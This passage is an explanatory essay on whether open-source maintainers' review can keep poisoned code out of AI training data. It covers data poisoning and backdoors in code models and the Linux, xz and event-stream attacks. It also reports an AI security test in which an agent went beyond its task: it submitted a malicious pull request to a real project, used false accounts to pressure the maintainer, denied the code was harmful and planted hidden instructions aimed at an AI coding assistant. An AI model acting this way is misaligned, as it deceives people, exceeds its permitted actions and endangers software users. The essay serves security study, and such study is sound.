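# Whether open-source maintainers can keep poisoned code out of AI training data

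## How code travels from a contributor to a training corpus

AI models learn to write code from a training corpus, a collection of existing text and code. Much of the code in these collections comes from open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and copy. Open-source projects usually keep their code on a hosting service such as GitHub, in a repository, which is a set of files with a record of the changes to them.

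Each open-source project has at least one maintainer, who decides what code enters it. Maintainers review code for the sake of the project and its users, but their decisions also affect anyone who later trains a model on the code. Some public code is poisoned, meaning that somebody put it there on purpose to do harm. If maintainers keep most poisoned code out of their projects, they might also be filtering training data, at no cost to the companies that train models. That depends on what happens to code at each step between the programmer who writes it and the corpus.

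### The path of one change

Suppose a programmer finds that a small open-source library misreads dates before 1970, and writes a fix. As an outsider, the programmer lacks merge rights, the permission to add changes to the project's official code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual way to contribute without them. The contributor makes either a branch, which is a parallel line of work inside the repository, or a fork, which is a separate copy of the whole repository. The contributor saves the work there in commits, which are recorded sets of edits, and then opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone with merge rights must accept before it enters the project.

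A maintainer reviewing the pull request sees a description, the commits, the results of any automated tests and security scans, and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. The maintainer can ask for revisions, reject the change or merge it. Merging puts the date fix into the main, or default, branch, which holds the official current version of the project's code. A repository can have many other branches for unfinished or experimental work, but only one default branch, according to GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests*.

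Projects choose whether to enforce code review. Someone with merge rights can send a change straight to the main branch unless the project has set up rules against it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from programmer to user, lists this as a threat and recommends branch protection rules to prevent it.

Most people who use the date library will never open its repository. They install a release file, which the maintainer packages from the code and uploads to a package registry, a public service such as npm or PyPI. Because packaging is a separate step, the release file can differ from the code in the repository. This happened in the event-stream incident, which SLSA catalogues. An attacker controlled a harmless-looking package that other software relied on, and published a malicious version without updating the source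 code to match, so someone reading the repository would not have found the malicious part.

The next copy goes to an archive. The largest is Software Heritage, a non-profit that aims to preserve all publicly available source code. Its co-founder Zacchiroli (2026) explains that programs called listers list the projects on GitHub, GitLab, PyPI and other services, and loaders then fetch the files and their history, storing identical files only once. According to Software Heritage (2026), the archive covers more than 420 million projects and held 28 billion source files by March 2026. In its guide for researchers, Software Heritage warns that it "collects data indiscriminately from code hosting places", so the date library enters the archive regardless of its quality.

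Corpus builders take a snapshot from an archive, a copy of repositories as they stood on one date, which later corrections do not change. In early 2025 Software Heritage's archive was one to two years behind on most new repositories and recent updates, though the organisation planned to cut the delay to days or weeks. A delay of a year or more gives maintainers time to remove poisoned code from the main branch before the archive's next visit. If people recognise the code as malicious only after the visit, it stays in the copy and can pass into every corpus that draws on that copy unless the corpus builder removes it.

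The best-documented example of the last step is The Stack v2, a corpus from BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues report in *Name of the Stack v2* (2024) that they started with the archive as it stood in September 2023, took the most recently archived main branch of every GitHub repository, and filtered the files by criteria such as licence and duplication. For their largest model they kept about 528 million files in 32 popular programming languages. If a maintainer had merged the date fix in time, it would have been a candidate for inclusion, but the file itself would not have shown whether anyone had reviewed it.

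Few developers have published this much about their training data. Lozhkov and colleagues note that the makers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder released their models without disclosing the training data, and that OpenAI and Google did not publish the development details of GPT-4 and Gemini. The path through public archives is therefore well documented for open corpora, but outsiders can only guess how closely commercial developers follow it.

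### Repositories without a reviewer

The programmer with the date fix could also have avoided maintainers altogether by creating a new repository. The owner of a repository holds the merge rights to it, so nobody else has to approve what goes in. GitHub's *Quickstart for repositories* takes a newcomer through creating one and committing a first change in five minutes, with no reviewer involved. GitHub hosted 630 million projects in 2025 and was gaining 230 repositories a minute, or about 330,000 a day, according to company figures in heise online's *GitHub* (2025).

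This openness also limits what maintainers can achieve by rejecting a pull request. Rejection keeps the change out of one project, but if the contributor made the change in a public fork, the fork stays online until somebody deletes it, and an archive can copy it like any other repository.

Even established projects often have only one maintainer, who can review other people's contributions but may merge their own changes without review. Open Source Security (2025), a blog and podcast, examined 11.8 million projects in the public catalogue ecosyste.ms and found that about 7 million had a single maintainer. The true number is higher, since the catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million. The share was only somewhat lower for popular software, with one maintainer for about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages that had more than a million downloads in a month. These counts do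 not measure review directly, because a lone maintainer may ask a friend to check a change and a large team may merge one without reading it.

GitHub's activity figures do not show how much code is reviewed either. In the year to 30 September 2026, its users made 34.3 billion commits and merged 1.3 billion pull requests, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Dividing one number by the other would not give the share of code reviewed, because a single pull request can hold many commits, the totals generally include private repositories, and a developer can open a pull request and merge it alone.

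The same figures show how fast reviewing work could grow. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, when they drafted 110 million, about six times the March number. Developers also uploaded code to GitHub more often in 2026 than in the two previous years combined (Constantin 2026, *GitHub Universe*). A maintainer who reads every change by hand now has far more to read, but reviewers can use AI too, so each submission won't necessarily get less care.

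### Three kinds of poisoned code

Attackers who put harmful code in public have different targets, and a reviewer would need to look for different things in each case.

Some poisoned code is malware, which targets the people who install or run the software. SLSA lists an incident in which a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. Attackers without access to a real project can use typosquatting, which means publishing a malicious package under a name that developers easily mistake for a popular one, as somebody did with the JavaScript tool Browserify. Such a package can have its own repository, with the attacker as its only maintainer.

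In other poisoned code, the attacker plants a vulnerability, a weakness that may have no visible effect until someone who knows about it uses it to break in. It can look like an ordinary programming mistake, which makes it harder to recognise than a program that steals passwords. The best-known recent case was in 2024, when a trusted maintainer of the compression tool xz inserted a hidden way into computers.

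A third target is the models that learn from the code. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can give a model a backdoor through data poisoning, the insertion of chosen examples into training data. A model with a backdoor behaves normally except when its input contains a certain cue, so its developer's routine tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. As an example of the possible harm, the paper describes tools that summarise pull requests for reviewers. A model with a backdoor could describe a dangerous change as harmless, and a maintainer who relied on the summary could merge it. The poisoned examples need not harm anyone who runs the software, so a maintainer who checks only for malware and bugs could reasonably accept them.

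Wang and colleagues name two ways for poisoned code to reach a corpus through public repositories. The attacker can get a pull request merged into a popular project, or publish the code in their own repository and wait for a corpus builder to collect it. Maintainers can block only the first route. Wang and colleagues say publishing a repository has "minimal barriers", but they judge both routes laborious and uncertain because the attacker cannot know which repositories a corpus builder will take. An attacker could instead alter a finished dataset and redistribute it, which maintainers cannot prevent. Wang and colleagues consider this less practical because most developers prefer datasets from well-known institutions.

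Poisoned code is meant to do harm, so the term excludes vulnerabilities that programmers introduce by mistake. An accidental flaw and a planted one can be identical, and a model would learn the same thing from both. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence, because a count of vulnerable files in public repositories includes accidental flaws and so doesn't measure the number of attacks. A maintainer's success at finding accidental flaws is also weak evidence that they can find planted ones, since an attacker has a reason to make the flaw hard to see.

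### Four conditions for a filter

The security framework SLSA defines source code as having integrity when it represents what its producer intended, the project followed all its expected processes, and nobody modified the code after the project accepted it. That definition suits a user who has decided to trust a particular producer. SLSA does not address organisations that make malicious software on purpose, and it describes the decision to trust a producer as "a judgement call with no straightforward answer". A corpus builder who collects code from millions of strangers cannot make that judgement for each of them. Maintainers' decisions can filter such a collection only if four conditions hold.

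*Coverage* means that someone other than the author reviewed the code that the corpus builder collected. It is measured by the reviewed share of the corpus, which may be larger or smaller than the reviewed share of all code on GitHub, depending on which repositories the builder picks.

*Accuracy* means that review catches poisoned code. Review can miss it because the attacker has made a harmful change look harmless, or because the reviewer approves the change without reading it, which programmers call rubber-stamping. SLSA lists both failures and states that it currently addresses neither.

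*Loyalty* means that the reviewers are not the attackers. It fails if two trusted people collude, one writing a bad change and the other approving it. It also fails if one person poses as several using sock puppets, false identities that may vouch for one another. A project can require more reviewers or more senior ones, but SLSA warns that doing so brings diminishing returns.

*Integrity*, in the narrower sense that matters for a corpus, means that the code collected is the code maintainers approved. It fails if an intruder changes the code without the maintainers' approval, as happened when an attacker broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious commits. It can also fail through a force-push, an upload that replaces a repository's recorded history instead of adding to it, or through a release file that does not match the repository.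 Two kinds of technical record can help protect integrity, though neither shows whether the code is safe. Provenance is a record of where code came from, who changed it and how it was built, and an attestation is a signed, checkable statement about how a piece of software was produced.

Average figures for any one condition can mislead when attackers are free to choose their route. Suppose that maintainers review half of the files in a corpus and catch nine in ten of the poisoned ones they see, that all of them are honest, and that nobody alters the files afterwards. If attackers spread their code evenly, review stops 45% of it. If they put all of it in repositories that nobody reviews, review stops none. The following sections test the conditions in turn against documented attacks and published measurements, beginning with accuracy.

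## What maintainers' review catches and what it misses

Measuring the accuracy of maintainers' review requires knowing how many poisoned changes reached reviewers and how many the reviewers stopped. The first number is seldom known for real attacks, because nobody counts the poisoned changes that go unnoticed. Researchers can get around this by submitting faulty changes themselves. In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted such changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling its developers.

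### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

Kernel developers submit changes by email instead of through GitHub pull requests. A contributor sends a proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list. Anyone on the list can comment, and the maintainer of that part of the kernel accepts or rejects the patch.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu suspected that a small patch could fix a real but minor bug while introducing a worse one that reviewers would overlook. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". After the summary of their paper caused an outcry, *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) explained that they wanted to make the Linux kernel's patching process safer. They had studied 138 earlier patches in which other people had introduced bugs, to learn why such patches are hard to catch. Then they emailed the kernel community three incorrect patches of their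 own, each changing fewer than five lines. By their account, they waited for a maintainer to reply that a patch looked good, then immediately pointed out the bug and supplied a correct version. They wrote that maintainers confirmed in all three cases that they would not use the faulty patch, and that none of the three entered any version of Linux.

The following spring, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, compiled its own account. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) traced five patches to two email accounts in the names of George Acosta and James Bond.

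| Sent in August 2020 | The patch | First reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August, "James Bond" | A genuine but incomplete fix, unrelated to the experiment, which the researchers say went out under the false name by accident | None | The maintainer ignored it, since developers had by then recognised the name as false |
| 9 August, "James Bond" | Faulty, and copied from an earlier submission | After 7 hours | Maintainers quickly saw that it was invalid and rejected it |
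| 20 August, "George Acosta" | Meant to be faulty, but correct | After 7 days | The maintainer accepted it |
| 20 August, "George Acosta" | Faulty | After 5 hours | A reviewer saw the error and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored |
| 21 August, "James Bond" | Faulty | After 6 days | The maintainer found the error and suggested another approach, and the sender apologised |

The two accounts disagree about who found the faults. Wu and Lu say that maintainers approved the faulty patches and that the researchers then warned them. The board says that reviewers or maintainers recognised all three patches as wrong, and that the one who offered corrections on 20 August never received a better patch. It concluded that "our patch-review processes worked as intended".

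The researchers and the Linux Technical Advisory Board also disagree about the patch that the maintainer accepted. The researchers' paper presented it as faulty, but the board found that they had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works and had written a valid change by mistake. After the maintainer accepted it, they asked whether it was all right and were told that it was. Developers removed it in 2021 only because the kernel does not accept contributions under false names. The University of Minnesota later sided with the board. In the *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), its computer science department counted four patches in the experiment, one of them valid, and confirmed that review had stopped the bad ones.

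The board's members were judging a process that they help to run. The IEEE S&P'21 Program Committee (2021), which ran the security conference that had accepted the paper, was less involved in that process and not as impressed. It examined the patches and agreed that developers had refused all three faulty ones, but found that they had done so for various reasons, "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". Maintainers turn patches down for bad timing, poor explanations or distrust of the sender as well as for errors. A patch refused for reasons unrelated to its bug still stays out of the main branch, and so out of a corpus built from it. But such a refusal is a poor guide to whether maintainers would stop the next attack, because an attacker can choose a more convincing name and write a better explanation.

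Even on the board's reading, the test covered only three submissions, which Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, pointed out are too few for any meaningful statistics. If each catch is independent of the others, reviewers who catch only half of such patches would still stop three in a row one time in eight. At the usual 5% threshold, three catches out of three rule out only catch rates below about 37%. The kernel is also an unusually favourable place for review, since it has a public mailing list and separate maintainers for its many parts, whereas most projects in the ecosyste.ms catalogue have a single maintainer.

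### What the re-review found

After its August 2020 experiment, the Minnesota group sent nothing to the kernel for seven months. On 6 April 2021 it submitted five low-quality patches, and developers suspected another experiment. On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer and member of the advisory board, asked the group to stop, and then told other maintainers to reject everything from the university until they had sorted the matter out.

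The suspicion was wrong. The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) explained that the new patches came from a project to automatically detect bugs introduced by other people's patches. As late as 29 April, a message about the re-review still described the university's commits as submitted in bad faith. Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, reminded colleagues on the mailing list that the deception had taken place in 2020, not 2021, and asked whether the kernel community owed the researchers an apology too.

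The Linux Foundation asked the researchers to disclose the faulty patches in full and withdraw their paper, according to an LWN article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew it on 26 April, saying they had experimented on the kernel community without its permission and did not want others to copy their method. The conference's four reviewers had placed the paper in the top 5% of submissions. After an investigation, the programme committee called its description of the patches ambiguous and in some cases misleading, and found no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims.

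While the dispute went on, developers re-examined the work that the Minnesota researchers had contributed in earlier years. This told them more about review than the experiment had, because maintainers had accepted these patches in the ordinary way and the sample was far larger. Mason and colleagues sorted 435 commits:

- 349 were correct.
- 39 needed fixing or removal, including the valid patch sent under the name George Acosta.
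- 25 had been wrong, but other developers had already fixed or reverted them.
- 12 no longer mattered, because developers had since removed the code that they changed.
- 9 dated from before the research group existed.
- 1 was incorrect and came out at its author's request.

Excluding the Acosta patch, 64 mistaken changes had passed review, or about 15% of the total. The university maintains that all its patches from before the experiment were honest attempts to fix bugs, which would make these mistakes accidental. Many may have had no effect on security, because the board counted a commit as incorrect if it needed a fix of any kind.

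The 15% is the share of accepted changes that were wrong. The share of wrong changes that maintainers caught is unknown, because the board did not count refusals. Maintainers would have caught half of the group's mistakes if they had refused another 64 of its faulty patches, and nine in ten if they had refused 576, and the board's figures are compatible with either.

The re-review also gives an idea of how long mistakes last. Other developers had found 25 of the 64 during their normal work, and another 38 were still uncorrected when the emergency search began. The group had contributed most of its patches between 2018 and 2020, so many of these errors had probably been in the official kernel for a year or more. A snapshot taken at the start of 2021 would have included them.

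Kernel developers disagreed about whether accidental errors reveal anything about planted ones. In a comment under LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), a developer with the username viro challenged the idea that malicious intent leaves a mark reviewers could recognise in a patch, and asked for evidence. Another reader, PengZheng (2021), replied to the article that deliberate attackers could introduce vulnerabilities "much more difficult to find out". Both points are reasons not to be reassured by the re-review. If planted flaws look like accidents, reviewers will miss some of them, as they missed the accidental ones, and if attackers hide them well, reviewers will miss more. But unlike honest mistakes, planted flaws may come from a suspicious sender, which can prompt reviewers to look more closely. Developers ignored one of the "James Bond" patches for this reason.

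A closer review takes a lot of work. David A. Wheeler noted in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that the board thanked 85 developers in its report for their help. The developers needed two weeks to review 435 commits, most of them small fixes.

### The backdoor that skipped review

An earlier attack on the kernel shows a narrower success for open-source review than its reputation suggests. In November 2003, somebody inserted two lines into a copy of the kernel's source code that would have given an attacker full control of a computer running it. Miller and Barr, in *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt*, called the discovery a "stunning verification" of the saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow.

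At the time, kernel developers kept the master copy of their code in a system called BitKeeper. Some disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also published an automatically generated copy in an older system, CVS. The attacker broke into the public machine that held the CVS copy and edited the code. The change falsely appeared in the log under the name of David Miller, a well-known kernel developer, according to Linux Today's *KernelTrap*. The attacker never submitted the change to a maintainer, so none had approved it.

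Larry McVoy (2003), BitMover's founder, described the discovery in an email to kernel developers. Every night an automatic script compared the files on the public machine with BitMover's internal copy and sent a message if they differed. The script flagged the altered file, and McVoy investigated and restored the original. The whole episode took less than 24 hours. McVoy thought that without the check the change would have gone unnoticed, and that a developer working from the CVS copy could then have passed it to the official kernel in an ordinary patch. According to a later account, Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, McVoy noticed that the change lacked a link to a record of its approval. In both accounts, the clue was a mismatch in the records that could be seen without understanding the code.

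Reviewers might well have missed the attempted Linux backdoor. According to Princeton CITP's *Linux Backdoor Attempt Thwarted*, published when the news broke, most programmers would overlook the problem on a casual reading. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told Miller and Barr that a similar change in the core of a project could be very hard to detect, because two lines out of five million do not stick out.

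The attack is therefore mainly an integrity problem. An automatic comparison takes little effort to repeat and can show that a copy differs from what maintainers approved, but it cannot show that the approved version is safe. If a maintainer had accepted the same two lines as a patch, both copies would have contained them and the script would have found no difference. Conversely, a corpus builder who collects code from mirrors and other copies can pick up code that the maintainers never saw.

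### An AI agent applies pressure

In July 2026, an AI agent submitted a malicious pull request to a project and argued with the maintainer over it. The agent was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, but nobody had told it to approach the project.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

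One Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target inside the test by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It opened a pull request and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. These efforts lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

A bystander was the first to warn, in the public discussion, that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent denied it, altered the code and used a second account to vouch for the first. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him begin to doubt his judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, assessed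 it with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and became certain again that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it cautioned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people's vigilance and not on a technical barrier. The maintainer might have spotted the malicious code without help, but the warning came from somebody with no role in the project, and a small repository can't count on such a person turning up. The agent's method also worked to some extent on the bystander. Two accounts that agree look like independent evidence, and a reviewer who is unsure about a piece of code may reasonably give weight to other users' reports.

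The test's conditions limit how far its results apply to AI agents in general. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in hacking, so these were not the models as the public gets them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits, but agents also behaved this way in some runs with the right instructions. Nobody had explicitly told them not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well. It is unclear how far the agent understood it was dealing with real people. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic nevertheless called its model's behaviour severe.

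The Hacker News warned that 17 actions against two is "a count, not a rate". Unsanctioned action occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates allow a fair comparison of the models only if both worked under the same conditions. They are even less useful for estimating how often maintainers would refuse malicious code, since many of the 19 actions did not involve a reviewer.

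### Reviewers' time

Bad submissions take up maintainers' time even when they fail. In the 2020 experiment, one reviewer taught an apparent beginner how to correct a patch that the sender knew was wrong. Mason and colleagues complained that the researchers had wasted "the resource that is in shortest supply in our community". Wu and Lu conceded this, apologised, and observed that open-source maintenance is understaffed.

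AI agents now draft a large share of GitHub's pull requests, and they can use up maintainers' review time much faster than two researchers with Gmail accounts can. A maintainer with five hours a week and ten pull requests to review can spend half an hour on each. If the number of pull requests doubles, each gets 15 minutes, or half of them have to wait. The part of the job most likely to suffer is the careful reading needed to catch a well-disguised flaw.

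The kernel maintainers' dispute with the University of Minnesota was an early case of this problem. The patches of April 2021 came from a well-intentioned project on automatic bug detection, but maintainers could not tell them from an attack. They first responded by refusing everything from the university, which was quick but shut out good work along with bad. Kroah-Hartman had initially proposed reverting the university's earlier contributions, and kept many of them only because reviewers found them valid. A ban also does little against someone who uses a false name, as the researchers had done in 2020 and the AI agent did in 2026.

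The advisory board's longer-term recommendations moved some of the checking to the sender. According to LWN's summary, they included an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the kernel. Kees Cook (2021), a member of the board, later wrote that the two sides had agreed to support mentoring, both within the research group and in public. Projects could similarly ask people who submit AI-written code to have someone who understands the change check it first. This would spare maintainers a lot of careless submissions, but it would not stop an attacker, who can claim to have done the check.

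Wu and Lu had suggested a similar promise, in which contributors declare that they do not intend to introduce bugs. Their own experiment shows that this would achieve little. Kernel contributors already have to agree to a legal statement about the work they submit, and the board noted that the university appeared to have let its researchers agree to it under false identities.

Their other proposal, better tools for testing patches automatically, is more promising, and AI models now make this kind of help widely available. Demir used an AI model to check his conclusion about the malicious pull request. But attackers can also target the AI tools. SC Media reports that the agent in the AISI test left hidden instructions in another project by the same developer, meant to manipulate the developer's AI coding assistant. A maintainer can save time by having an AI model read submissions first, but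 has to make sure that instructions in the submitted text cannot influence the model's verdict.

### Attempts that never enter the record

All the attempts in this section failed, but that does not show that review works well. If maintainers catch nine in ten poisoned changes and attackers make 100 attempts, the public hears of 90 failed attacks. The public also hears of 90 if maintainers catch only one in ten and attackers make 900 attempts, but then 810 poisoned changes sit undetected in official code. A list of past incidents would look the same in both situations, because it can include an attack only after somebody has discovered it. CNCF's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack*, for example, is an entry in one such list, a public catalogue of software compromises.

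A reader of LWN applied this to the Minnesota case, writing that an attacker who did not publish a paper could equally have sent the deliberately broken patches, and that "most likely they would never be spotted". That is a guess, and the re-review offers some evidence against "never", since other developers had found 25 faulty commits before it began. But the kernel's developers re-examined 435 old commits only because the researchers had revealed what they were doing.

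Maintainers may also be catching more than the record suggests, because successful refusals can go unrecorded. Another LWN reader remarked that a ban on a university is news, while a ban on an unknown individual is not. A maintainer who receives a strange pull request from a new account may close it within a minute and never report it.

Measuring a reliable catch rate requires tests in which somebody knows how many bad changes were submitted. The programme committee recommended a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, which in its view would have been at least as informative as the Minnesota study and much less harmful. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu favoured asking a community's leaders to approve such a study in advance. Either approach makes the test less realistic. Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, and their results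 would then overstate the catch rate in practice.

Such tests would also measure only how maintainers treat changes from outsiders. The attacker in the xz case had merge rights.

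## Attackers who become maintainers

Open-source projects usually give merge rights to people who have contributed good work for a long time. Somebody using the name Jia Tan earned merge rights this way at xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, and then used them to release a backdoor. Review can't protect a project from an attacker who is also the reviewer, and xz is the best-documented case of a maintainer who was not loyal to the project.

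### The takeover of xz

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) pieced together the attack's history from public emails and code changes. Lasse Collin had worked on xz since 2005 and was its only core maintainer. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* dates Jia Tan's GitHub account to January 2021. Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch that October. More patches followed, and Collin began merging them in February 2022.

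In April 2022 a newcomer, Jigar Kumar, complained on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. When Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer, Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Two weeks later Ens brought up those problems in an email urging him to hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

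Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* describes complainers who had no online presence outside the xz mailing list. Some used the email service Proton Mail, with encryption keys created within days of their first messages. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the accounts fitted a familiar pattern of manipulation, but that this could be a coincidence.

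By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published their first release and had Google's automated bug-finding service send its reports about xz to Jia Tan's own address. The malicious files entered the repository on 23 February 2024, and releases with the backdoor followed on 24 February and 9 March. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

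| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless patches, no visible pressure | 29 October 2021 to 22 April 2022 | Almost 6 months |
| Pressure on Collin | 22 April to 29 June 2022 | Almost 10 weeks |
| Gradual handover, up to the first known use of merge rights | 29 June to 30 December 2022 | 6 months |
| Work as a trusted maintainer | 30 December 2022 to 23 February 2024 | Almost 14 months |
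| Malicious files in the repository, undiscovered | 23 February to 28 March 2024 | 34 days |

In the last stage, Jia Tan and a new group of apparent sock puppets pressed Linux distributions (complete operating systems built around Linux) to adopt the new version. A Debian contributor objected that someone other than the package's usual maintainer was making such a large update. One of the new accounts replied that fixing an error mattered more than debating policy, and Debian accepted the update on 27 March.

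Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor a day later, after noticing that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. He measured 0.8 seconds for a failed login with the new version of xz, against 0.3 seconds without it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He first suspected a problem in Debian's package, then traced it to xz itself.

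Several safeguards were missing. In 2022, Collin had no fellow maintainer to share the work or question the handover. Jia Tan's public identity consisted of online accounts and a record of good patches. Once promoted, Jia Tan could merge changes without approval and package and sign release files alone. The signatures correctly showed who had made the files, but users had no routine way to check that the files matched the repository.

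### What a copy of the repository would have held

Freund reported that most of the malicious code was in the repository, in files disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the release files. A compression tool needs odd and damaged compressed files for testing, and a reviewer cannot read these like source code. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation had explained that many of the test files were handmade and had no source code.

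Collin's statement, *xz backdoor*, describes the test files as harmless without the activating script, which never entered the repository. Removing the files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight commits, and the project decided to leave the history alone. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found 690 commits with Jia Tan as author. Eight is little more than 1% of that, although the true share is higher because Colomar counted copies of a change in different branches separately. A random sample of these commits would almost certainly have made Jia Tan look like a good contributor.

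One piece of sabotage was in plain text. Jia Tan's change to the project's build settings on 28 February 2024 included a tiny typo that disabled a protective feature of xz. The project's records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the typo.

A copy of the main branch from early March 2024 would therefore have contained the disguised test files and the typing error, but not the script that made the backdoor work. A corpus builder who kept only files in programming languages, as BigCode did for its largest model, would also have removed the test files. The remaining files could hardly have taught a model the backdoor. A builder who collected release files would have picked up the script, and so might one who copied Debian's repositories, because Debian imports the release files of the software it distributes.

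Jia Tan had a reason to keep the script out of the repository, where developers might read it. Someone who wants to influence a model must instead put poisoned examples in the main branch as readable text. With Jia Tan's merge rights, that person could have added them on any day for more than a year.

### The handover of event-stream

A much quicker takeover had succeeded in 2018. Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a package that helps JavaScript programs process data, and owned 421 other packages. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) notes that regular releases of event-stream had stopped two years earlier, yet 3,931 other packages still used it. When a user called right9ctrl offered to help, Tarr gave them the right to merge code and publish on npm.

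Tarr (2018) explained in *statement on event-stream compromise* that he had written the package for fun, had long since moved on, and that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". Sharing access with contributors had been common among JavaScript developers. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* mentions a popular 2013 blog post that advised maintainers to give commit access to everyone who sent them a pull request.

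The new maintainer, right9ctrl, began with harmless changes on 4 September 2018. Five days later, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a small package called flatmap-stream, so anyone who installed event-stream also got flatmap-stream. According to Snyk, the malicious version of flatmap-stream came out on 5 October. It targeted the developers of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code got into several public versions of the wallet and was built to steal from users who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. It did nothing on other computers, which helps explain how it reached about 8 million downloads unnoticed.

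On 29 October a programmer reported an odd warning about outdated code in a tool that relied on event-stream. Three weeks later another user suspected an attack, and npm removed the malicious package on 26 November, 52 days after its release. Snyk thinks the package would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning.

CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* explains that the malicious code was only in the package on npm, so the repositories again contained little that could affect a model trained on them. Event-stream's main branch referred to flatmap-stream for only one week. The attacker then removed the reference in a new version, but people who stayed on the older version kept receiving the malicious code.

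### Openness or luck

Some people regard the discovery of the xz backdoor as a success for open source. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's administrator told The Intercept that Freund could find it before it shipped widely only because the project was open. There is good evidence for this. Freund had no connection with xz, yet he could trace a slow login to the responsible code, compare the release files with the repository and publish his findings for others to check. Debian withdrew the new version the same day he warned it. An outsider could have reported the delay in a closed product, but would have had a much harder time finding the cause.

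Freund's discovery was arguably lucky. He was not looking for a backdoor and wrote that he was not a security researcher. He became suspicious because of a slow login, a side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided. He also wrote that "luckily" few distributions had yet adopted the two releases, and most of those only in test versions. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* names Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux among the systems that carried them.

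An earlier clue came on 4 March 2024, when automated tests on Red Hat's distributions began reporting errors caused by the backdoor. The developers who saw the errors trusted the maintainer, Jia Tan, to explain them. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, and stopped the errors the next day by replacing the malicious files with new ones. The attacker may have been in a hurry, because on 29 February a developer had proposed, for unrelated reasons, a change to another program that would have defeated the attack.

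Someone became suspicious of xz by chance, and openness let one person confirm the suspicion quickly. Together, chance and openness were just enough to protect xz's users. They would protect training data less, because in both xz and event-stream the first clue came from software that misbehaved when somebody ran it. Code written to influence a model doesn't need to slow a login or set off a warning, and possibly nobody will ever run it.

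### Attempts since xz

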